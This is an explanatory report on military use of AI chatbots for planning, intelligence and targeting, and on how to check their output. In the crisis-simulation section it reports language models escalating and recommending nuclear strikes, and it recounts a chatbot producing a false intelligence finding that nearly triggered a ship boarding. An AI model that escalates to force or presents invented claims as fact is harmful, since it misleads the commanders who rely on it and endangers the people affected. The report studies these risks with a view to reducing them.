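The 36% figure comes from an item about Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit programme that brings AI planning tools to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. It appears alongside an eBook from Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. The item identifies the tester only as a "leading defense research organization", so outsiders can't examine the method. Still, 36% is more believable for a whole staff than 400-fold, because software can shorten the reading but officers still have to discuss what they have read.

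The Army is testing its own tool, COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action and lets leaders direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory said in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) that the tool "could" cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but the announcement came out during the exercise and gave no results. The laboratory still plans to study how generative AI changes the duties of a planning staff and which skills planners will need most.

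In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a think-tank study paid for by the Pentagon's AI office, Jensen found that smaller staffs with AI agents produced better options more quickly than larger traditional ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through two cases on paper, ammunition resupply and daily air sortie planning. It concluded that AI could let commanders reconsider the decades-old 72-hour timetable for planning a day's sorties, but no staff demonstrated this in the study.

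### How models behave in simulated crises

Some courses of action involve force, so it matters whether a model tends to suggest the more forceful ones. Researchers have mostly studied this by assigning models the role of national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began much of the debate. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each as 2ˣ − 4, where x is the level. De-escalation (level 1) scores −2, and a nuclear attack (level 6) scores 60.

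All five models escalated at the start, and none of their escalation scores fell significantly over the game. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, about 7% of the actions of a GPT-4 version without safety training, and none of standard GPT-4's. These models are now old and the simulations had no human players, so the results don't show how current models behave or how officers would have acted in the same game.

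Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argued that the alarm was premature. They repeated part of the experiment with one small model and added an instruction of under 50 words to consider de-escalation before acting. The average score fell by 57%, and there were no nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48%. Both precautions are easy to take. But if so short an instruction can make a model less aggressive, a carelessly aggressive instruction may well make it more so. The scoring ignored whether the countries achieved their aims.

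The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's move before choosing its own. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because a feature of the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

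The most relevant finding for a military staff is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Even so, a headquarters that tests a chatbot in an exercise without time pressure should not assume it will give similar advice in a crisis. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged risk-taking. Payne notes that "no one proposes" that such models make nuclear decisions.

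*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to staff work because the models recommend a course of action instead of playing a leader over many turns. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model. For some models, nearly all of those answers recommended threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts.

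An officer who asks only once may therefore get a recommendation that the next attempt would contradict. Asking several times takes little effort, and disagreement among the answers warns the officer that the facts supplied don't settle the matter. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Recommendations can also vary with language. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

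None of these experiments measured how staff officers respond to a chatbot's advice. An officer might reject an aggressive option at once, or accept it because it came with a confident explanation. The studies show that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can change the options a commander receives, so a staff should record which model and prompt it used.

### What the military has put into use

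The uses that Central Command described in 2024 for CENTGPT, its chatbot on the secret network, did not include drafting courses of action. AFCEA quotes Moore, the command's technology chief, as saying that users could check its answers quickly because they understood the subject. That is a fair point about specialists, but it applies less to an officer asking about an unfamiliar field.

The Army's VictorBot answers soldiers' questions, such as how to set up electronic warfare equipment for a mission. It is part of Victor, a platform with a Reddit-like forum. According to IBTimes UK, the bot combines soldiers' posts into an answer and cites the threads it used. NDTV reports that the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, mentioned more than 500 data sources. Soldiers can trace an answer through its citations, but advice about one unit's radios may be wrong for another's.

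In August 2026 the Army confirmed that a first group of soldiers and civilians was testing the VICTOR platform. U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) gave autumn as the target for a wider launch. The "instant answers" it described for squad leaders and company commanders were still a goal.

Pacific Air Forces has announced a "sprint" to bring AI into the 613th Air Operations Center, which plans and directs air operations in the region. *Pacific Operator Training Day* (Patterson, 2026) describes the sprint's first event, held on 28 April. More than 100 people attended talks and small-group demonstrations at a museum in Pearl Harbor, and a classified session was planned for the next day. The organisers wanted the training to help automate slow tasks and speed up decisions. Patterson does not mention any plan that the centre made with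 AI.

Evidence from the war with Iran is more direct but comes largely from unnamed sources. In March 2026 a source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that the model mainly sifted intelligence reports, summarised findings and looked for patterns. The source said people still ran the targeting process. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days. The Pentagon had not said exactly how it used the tools, and CBS could not establish whether Claude played any part in the strike on a girls' school.

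Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, has been more open about its work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical specialists built dozens of prototype apps beside the command's staff during the war. Developers can improve a prototype quickly when they work next to its users, but the number of apps doesn't show how many the staff relied on.

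The most ambitious planning tool is Agent Network, the battle-management project in the January strategy. The Department of War announced its launch in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Software agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department named Palantir and Lumbra as contractors and three regional commands as partners. It said the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

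The announcement confirms that the project exists and identifies who is working on it. Most of the rest describes what is planned or expected, including faster targeting and testing "throughout development and fielding". It cites no exercise or operation in which a commander received an option within seconds, and gives no error rate.

Outside experts disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation per token and must fail on tasks that need more. The argument is weaker for agents, which can work through intermediate steps and pass calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, said agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but warned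 about confident agents that run without a log or a person responsible for the decision.

A defence intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that many offices were enthusiastically building agents. The official also said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

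## Checking a chatbot's answer before anyone acts on it

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which made the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

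### How the false report spread

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, and had intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) links only the intelligence to Hawaii, though some retellings place the analyst there too. The analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot and asked about the cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and gave a wrong answer.

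Next, the analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent the result out. This step may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because officers are used to relying on reports in that format, whereas they might well doubt a chatbot's reply. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

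Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board it when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that AI had helped write it, and then found the mistake.

At least two earlier checks had failed. The analyst either didn't compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest or missed the error when comparing them. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, reports that the analyst sent the document out without further verification. Nobody then stopped it before it reached the people planning the operation. Someone caught the error only by reading closely just before the boarding. The military can rely more on such a reading if a rule prompted it, because a hunch might not recur.

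The story comes from unnamed sources. According to the extract from CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two people mentioned the boarding party and two mentioned the aircraft. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The basic events are therefore fairly well supported, but the danger of war is one insider's judgement, and the boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

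CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official told the network that the government's own tools aren't necessarily very different from commercial ones. The cargo matters more because it could show whether the chatbot invented the nuclear parts or misjudged real equipment, such as vacuum pumps, that has both civilian and nuclear uses. A human analyst could easily make the second mistake too.

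The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, but an unnamed defence official replied to Europa Press (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, citing internal policy and operations security (keeping useful details from adversaries). The official said the department was committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously, but did not explain how it does so, and neither confirmed nor denied the story.

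Officials told CNN that the military has had other trouble with AI hallucinations, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The article also describes growing pressure on analysts to use AI to send out reports faster. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily, Torres adds. These are impressions, and the sources could only describe errors that somebody caught.

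### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Much of the classic research comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it running normally. About two-thirds of them later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared.

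In the same experiment, pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. So the statement of responsibility that Central Command's chatbot users signed may have changed little for those who didn't already feel responsible.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task that included watching for unusual events. Students without a computer aid caught 97% of the events. Those with a usually reliable aid caught only 59% of the events that the aid had missed. Both groups had the same instruments, but the students with the aid had apparently stopped watching them as closely.

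Experiments on national-security decisions have mostly tested civilians. The largest is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from a person or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with almost no experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. If the pattern holds for military staff, an hour-long introductory course could make some of them trust AI more.

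In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked more than 500 volunteers to look briefly at images and decide whether each showed an enemy or civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

In a simulated targeting task with 18 participants, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared software that organised information with software that recommended a decision. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes hurt participants' performance more if it recommended a decision. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

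None of these studies tested intelligence analysts reading a chatbot's report. An analyst who knows shipping well may be harder to mislead than a volunteer who has seen a picture briefly, though the false fire warning fooled airline pilots, who are also experts.

### Tracing, labelling and holding back a report

The US military has no single procedure for checking what AI produces. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Older rules for intelligence work address part of the problem. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for finished analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. That distinction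 is harder to see in a chatbot's answer because the tone is the same throughout.

A sensible check starts by tracing each claim to a source. Suppose a chatbot has drafted a report on a cargo ship from its manifest and some web pages. The ship and its cargo here are invented:

| Claim in the draft | Source | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| The ship left port on 3 April | Manifest, page 1 | Correct |
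| It is carrying 40 vacuum pumps | Manifest, page 6 | Correct |
| The buyer supplies a nuclear laboratory | Company website | Wrong company, with a similar name |
| The pumps are for enriching uranium | None | The chatbot's own inference |

Half the claims are correct, including all the ones that are easy to check. A hurried reader who confirmed the date and the number of pumps might trust the rest. The checker also has to open the documents, because asking the chatbot whether it is sure only produces more text from the same model, and a citation can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

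The draft also needs a label showing what the machine did. "AI-assisted" is too vague, because it would cover both correcting the spelling and identifying nuclear equipment. If it appeared on every document, readers would soon ignore it. A more useful label for the Chinese-ship report would have been:

> A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and intercepted communications. No specialist has confirmed this.

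With that label, readers would have known which sentence to doubt. The label has to stay attached when someone copies the claim into a briefing, which is easiest if it appears beside the claim and not just on the cover.

Next, a second person should check the draft, but that isn't enough by itself. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a machine's wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced those errors, but it didn't reduce how often they missed problems the machine had failed to flag. The second person should therefore work from the sources before seeing the chatbot's conclusion. For the ship, the analyst could have sent the manifest to an expert on nuclear equipment and asked what the items were for, without mentioning weapons.

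The office should hold back the report until these checks are complete, because a released report is hard to recall. Other people may already have quoted it, and another analyst's chatbot could find it in a database and present it as separate confirmation. If the matter is urgent, the office can phone commanders about the unconfirmed lead. They can then move forces closer during the checks, as long as everyone knows that the boarding depends on the result.

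Even a very accurate drafter needs this kind of check when a report is long. As an illustration, suppose one claim in 200 is false and a report contains 40 independent claims. The chance that it contains at least one false claim is:

1 − (199/200)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The chance that at least one false claim gets past the checkers falls to about 2% if they catch nine in ten, but is still almost 10% if they catch only half. The same formula applies to human drafters. Nobody has published the true error rate for military chatbots.

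The claims in a real answer usually depend on one another. If the identification of the cargo is wrong, so are the sentences about who ordered it and why it is urgent. Checking all 40 claims at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so when time is short the checker should start with the claim that would change the decision, which for the Chinese ship was the identification of the cargo.

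### The strike on the school in Minab

In late February 2026, at the start of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and TechSpot puts the total at 168 people, mostly children. Commentators often mention the strike alongside the Chinese ship, although the known causes are quite different. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators asked for an investigation of both.

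The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The imagery was seven years old. The Decoder cites the New York Times for the age of the imagery and the Los Angeles Times for the rest of this account.

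The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Any of these failures could happen without a chatbot. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. In Minab, as in Belgrade, the military had a false record before anyone chose the target, whereas in the case of the ship, the chatbot apparently introduced the false information.

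A checker who traced the claim "this building is a naval facility" to its source would have found it in the official database and approved it. To catch the mistake, the checker would have had to find out how old the record was and compare it with a recent picture or a public map. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparisons with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

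The military also has an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command vetted the school. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Investigators considered US forces likely to have been responsible, and press reports have described the old data and the missed note in detail. AI's role is much less certain. Anthropic's Claude, working inside the Maven system, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show the school was among them. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by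 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

If AI suggested the school, it was probably repeating the database's mistake. But it may have made the mistake harder to catch by adding to the number of targets. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. Officers with that many targets to approve have less time to question a building that looks ordinary in the files.

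### The argument over speed

*As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (Associated Press, May 2026) reported on commanders who wanted the Pentagon to be more careful. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, the programme that brought AI into military targeting, has criticised that targeting. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

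The shortage of people matters because checking takes labour. If checking each of 1,000 targets in a day takes one person half an hour, the total is 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The military could afford 63 people, but it would have to train them before a war, and they would need access to recent imagery.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, made a similar point about the Chinese ship (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Feng's newspaper, the Global Times, belongs to the Chinese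 state and has an obvious interest in publicizing American mistakes, but the point about speed and verification is sound.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that moving slowly is also dangerous. Officials told CNN that the US must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that could stay ahead. If a staff spends an hour confirming the position of a missile launcher, the crew may fire the missile or drive away before the staff finishes. The delay could kill people who are waiting for the decision.

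Staffs also make serious mistakes without AI. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets. The mistaken judgement became part of the case for invading Iraq. The coverage of the Chinese ship also contains a small human error. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN's text credits the officials who looked into the analyst's report.

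These are good reasons to compare a chatbot with real staff instead of perfect ones, but they do less to justify skipping the checks. The dispute over the tubes shows how useful an independent specialist can be if decision-makers listen. A chatbot also lets one analyst produce many more reports, so even if its error rate is no higher than a person's, more false claims will reach commanders unless checking increases too.

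How much checking is reasonable depends on how long the decision can wait. A cargo ship travelling 14 nautical miles an hour is slow enough that officials could have spent several hours on the manifest while aircraft or satellites followed the ship, and the boarding would have been no harder. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, so people have to do most of the checking in advance, by testing the system and deciding when it may fire. Fast decisions can save lives, but they can also kill people on the crew's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

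Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). But a person can be involved without having the time or sources to find a mistake. An analyst asked the chatbot about the Chinese ship and circulated the report, and commanders prepared the boarding, so the operation would have involved humans even if nobody had taken a second look at the cargo.

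## Photographing a chatbot in use and clearing the picture for release

A photograph of someone using a chatbot needs checking too. The reviewer has to consider how strangers will interpret every legible word in it, including words that everybody in the office understands.

### How an official image reaches the public

An official image is a photograph or video that the department's own people make and clear for public release. This is the job of a unit's public affairs office, which produces, clears and publishes the unit's pictures and news. The office usually starts with a purpose, such as showing that a base has trained its staff to use GenAI.mil. The photographer then arranges a time and place. If computers will be in the room, this is the time to find out which network each one is on, close whatever the picture doesn't need and decide what the chatbot will be doing.

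After the shoot, the photographer writes a caption, which is stored inside the image file. The Department of Defense's *Visual Information (VI)* (2011), the main instruction on official pictures, calls for the caption to cover who, what, when, where, how, how many and why. The *DoD Visual Information Style Guide (VISG)*, from DIMOC, the department's central imagery office, sets the house style.

Each picture also gets an identification number, the VIRIN, which doubles as its file name. *Pacific Operator Training Day 2026* (Patterson, 2026), a picture from the AI training event at Pearl Harbor in April, has the number 260428-F-ZZ222-7130. The number consists of the date, F for the Air Force, a code for the photographer, and four digits for the scene and the order of the shots. It has 19 characters with the hyphens, but the instruction gives the length as 18, apparently a leftover from an older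 format with one digit fewer. The Defense Media Activity's *All photos and graphics on official DoD websites must follow VIRIN naming* still describes that older format. If a picture later needs correcting, staff can use the number to find copies that haven't been renamed.

The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) requires a review before the release of official information on "military matters, national security issues, or subjects of significant concern". The office that produced the information must obtain clearance. A Pentagon office does the formal reviews, checking for classified or otherwise protected information and for conflicts with official policy. That office could hardly inspect every workshop photograph, so units usually clear routine pictures themselves. The visual information instruction states a preference for reviewing even combat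 photographers' unclassified pictures "at the lowest practical level". The reviewer may therefore be a colleague too used to the unit's jargon to notice it.

The unit then uploads the picture to the department's image service, DVIDS (the Digital Visual Information Distribution System, as of July 2026). Patterson's picture appeared there six days after the event. Official imagery is generally in the public domain, according to the Department of War (2021), so a newspaper, a satirist or a foreign embassy can use it as freely as another base can.

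Other offices often reuse pictures they didn't take. A second photograph titled *Pacific Operator Training Day 2026* (Patterson, 2026) appears on the website of Kadena Air Base in Japan, with the same caption as the first. The caption describes "an industry partner" briefing people on AI but doesn't name the company or the software, so staff at Kadena would have to ask someone in Hawaii what was on a screen.

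The Department of War's *Social Media Policy* also requires each post to be accurate, appropriate for the account, timely, in the right tone and approved for release. Contractors may help run an account but can't authorise a release. The tone requirement is the closest to a check on how an outsider will read a picture.

Under the same policy, account managers may remove a post only for a factual or typographical error, a breach of law, policy or a platform's terms, or a security concern, and they must acknowledge the removal publicly. The policy also warns that a removal can discredit the department if it appears to be an attempt to "avoid embarrassment". An office that posts an awkward but accurate and harmless picture may therefore have no clear ground for taking it down, which is a good reason to spend longer reviewing pictures before posting them.

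### Which rules are current

Most of these rules are older than GenAI.mil. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of instructions, showed the following versions in early September 2026. The operations security entry is a directive from a separate series.

| Subject | Number | Version | Main test for a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual information | 5040.02 | 2011, changed April 2018 | Has anyone altered it "to misinform or deceive"? |
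| Public release | 5230.09 and 5230.29 | 2019 and 2014, both changed February 2022 | Has it passed a security and policy review? |
| Operations security | 5205.02E | 2012, changed August 2020 | Could an adversary use the details in it? |
| Social media | 5400.17 | 2022, changed February 2025 | Is it accurate, appropriate, timely, in the right tone and approved? |
| AI in public affairs | 5400.19 | July 2025 | If AI made it, could anyone take it for a photograph? |

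The only recent changes in the table are the two dated 2025. The U.S. Army's *Streamlining and Clarifying Army Social Media Use for Organizations* (2025) builds on the revised social media instruction. In August 2026 the Department of War also replaced its 2011 instruction on training photographers and press officers with *Public Affairs and Visual Information Training and Education* (2026). The instruction on AI in public affairs covers press officers who use AI for their own work, but not, for example, a supply sergeant photographed while using a chatbot.

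Inside Defense quotes the 2012 directive as requiring staff to consider operations security "across the entire spectrum" of the department's work, to a degree that depends on the threat, the vulnerability, the risk and the available resources. The accompanying manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.02* (2008), includes tables for scoring the value of information and the probability of losing it. These tables suit a picture that shows how much fuel a unit has, but they are of little help when a picture shows a sentence that is harmless to security and looks terrible.

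### Why a chatbot screen is harder to clear than a radio or a map

A reviewer who sees a radio in a picture can ask a signals specialist whether the model is sensitive and whether the display shows a frequency. A map should carry a classification marking, and reviewers know to look for one. A chatbot screen, by contrast, may show almost anything, much of it in plain English that any viewer can read and form an opinion about.

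The prompt is the riskiest part of the picture because it shows what the user wants, often in a hurried note that the user never expected to publish. Abbreviations add to the risk because outsiders can misread them. The July 2026 picture, for example, showed a prompt to "create a WAR", which can stand for Weekly Action Report. The screen may also show file names, the titles of earlier chats, a marking for controlled information and the supplier's logo. The chatbot's answer may also contain a mistake, in which case the unit's own publicity will show the tool making an error.

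Viewers can also enlarge the picture. Patterson's is 5,454 by 3,629 pixels, so a monitor that fills a third of its width is 1,818 pixels wide in the file, almost as many as the 1,920 across an ordinary office monitor. If the screen is in focus and faces the camera, letters 16 pixels high on the monitor are still about 15 pixels high in the file. In a web preview 1,200 pixels wide, they shrink to about 3 pixels, which is too small to read, so anyone who approves the picture from the preview can't check text that viewers can read in the full-size file.

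### Three earlier pictures

In November 2012 the official website of the Duke and Duchess of Cambridge published pictures of Prince William working as a search-and-rescue pilot at RAF Valley in Wales. Some showed usernames and passwords for a military system. The Ministry of Defence reset the logins, and versions with the details obscured replaced the originals.

An Associated Press photograph taken at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency in July 2017 showed a password on a sticky note attached to a monitor. It drew little attention until January 2018, when the agency sent a false missile alert to the whole state and people began looking closely at pictures of its office. A spokesman confirmed that the password was genuine but said it was for an internal program that he believed was no longer in use. A picture can start causing trouble months after it appears, once its subject is in the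 news.

In the third case, a photograph revealed a software brand. On 30 April 2025 a Reuters photographer caught Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, checking a phone at a cabinet meeting. Viewers who enlarged the picture could read the names of senior officials in the message list and a line of text that identified the app as a modified version of Signal. The news site 404 Media traced the app to the company TeleMessage. Within days a hacker had broken into TeleMessage's systems, and the company suspended the service. The department has announced GenAI.mil's suppliers, so a Gemini logo reveals little, but the name of an unusual add-on or a version number could help an attacker.

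The ministry in London could repair most of the damage by changing the passwords, but an office that publishes a sinister-looking prompt can only explain what it meant after people have seen it.

### A checklist, applied to an invented photograph

The reviewer should first open the original file at full size. It also helps to have someone from outside the office read everything on the screen aloud, since they will stumble over the jargon.

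Suppose a base wants to show how its supply office is cutting paperwork. Staff Sergeant Reyes sits at a desk with GenAI.mil open, and the monitor fills a third of the frame. The draft caption is "Staff Sgt. Reyes uses AI to support mission planning." The sergeant has typed:

> Use the attached to build a kill list. One page, worst offenders first.

The attachment lists routine reports that the office would like to stop writing. The office jokingly calls them the "kill list."

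| Check | What the picture shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What does the prompt seem to ask for? | A list of people to kill | Don't show this prompt without an explanation |
| Could an abbreviation mean something else? | "POL reports" in the answer; POL is fuel and oil, but it could look like "political" | Spell it out or keep it out of view |
| Which file names and old chats are visible? | "June_fuel_shortfall.xlsx" and "Reword Hale counselling" | Stop: one may reveal a weakness, and the other concerns a named soldier |
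| Are there data markings? | A banner for controlled unclassified information | Stop until somebody establishes what it covers |
| What else is near the screen? | A phone list taped to the monitor | Take it down before the shoot |
| Is a supplier's brand visible? | Google's logo | Acceptable, but don't make it the subject |
| Is the answer right? | The heading promises ten reports, and the list has nine | Don't show it |
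| Is the caption true? | "Mission planning", for a job that is office paperwork | Rewrite it |
| How does the screen look without the caption? | Like an AI choosing targets | Assume that someone will crop it this way |

The picture fails the review. Either the file name or the chat about Hale would be enough to block its release, and the phone list might be too. The banner may mean only that the portal is allowed to hold controlled information, but the reviewer can't tell that from the photograph.

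A security reviewer could reasonably pass the kill list, because an adversary learns nothing useful from a plan to cancel some reports. But it would still be the part of the picture people remembered, and the words "mission planning" in the caption would make a clumsy joke look like an official account of choosing targets.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to retake the picture from a different angle, for example from behind the monitor with the sergeant's face in view. This is honest, but the picture no longer proves that a chatbot was involved, because the sergeant could be reading e-mail. Shallow focus can also hide the text on the screen. The camera data for the picture on Kadena's website show that it was taken at f/6.3 with a lens that opens to f/2.8. At f/2.8, less of the scene is sharp, so a screen some distance behind the subject may be too blurred to read. The camera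 records this blur when the picture is taken, so the photograph is not altered.

A blank screen or the portal's home page is also safe to show, but the picture will be dull and the caption can't describe the sergeant as drafting something.

The office can keep the screen interesting by staging a prompt with made-up data and a request anyone would understand, such as "Summarise these notes on truck repairs in five sentences". The ban on altering images applies to the photograph, so staff can arrange the scene beforehand. But if the caption presents the demonstration as real work, the picture misleads people in much the same way as an altered one would. An honest caption would be "Staff Sgt. Reyes demonstrates GenAI.mil with invented repair notes." The result looks a little like an advertisement and can fairly be called one. Somebody still has to run the checklist on the staged prompt and its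 answer.

The rules are strictest on editing the picture afterwards. The Department of Defense's visual information instruction forbids adding, removing or changing photographic details, so the office may not erase the prompt or paste in a better one. It may correct colour, contrast and sharpness. Cropping out the monitor would solve nearly all the problems with this picture. The instruction allows cropping if it doesn't misrepresent the event and the caption mentions it; the sample wording is "This image was cropped to emphasize the subject".

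Blurring the screen counts as masking, which the instruction permits for investigative, privacy, security or legal reasons. The office could therefore mask the fuel file and Hale's name. Masking the words "kill list" to spare the base some ridicule would stretch the rule, because none of the permitted reasons applies. Masking must also be obvious and disclosed in the caption, so a subtle blur that passes for poor focus would break the rule. Viewers who see masking will know that something was hidden and will guess at what it was. Solid blocks are safer than pixelation, because software can sometimes recover pixelated text. The office must keep the unedited original.

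The last option is a fuller caption:

> Staff Sgt. Reyes asks GenAI.mil which routine reports the supply office could stop writing. The office calls this its "kill list".

Adding a caption is the most honest remedy and probably the most interesting, since it keeps a real use and some office humour in the picture. It doesn't solve the problem of the fuel file. It also works only if people see the caption, and anyone can share the picture without it.

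For most pictures, shooting from a different angle is best. When the picture is meant to show the software, it is better to stage a prompt and say so in the caption. Preparing the prompt takes the photographer ten minutes.

### Pictures that AI made

Some official pictures about AI may not be photographs. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets press officers use generative AI to make or edit pictures, but they must disclose it and label anything photo-realistic as a photo illustration. If people are still likely to mistake the labeled picture for a photograph, staff must rework it until nobody would, even if another user removes the label. Offices that share a picture must keep any notice about AI that came with it.

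The instruction also recommends content credentials for all pictures, whether or not they involved AI. These are cryptographically sealed records of a file's origin and edits. The instruction warns press officers that the public may find AI-made pictures less credible even when they are correctly labeled.

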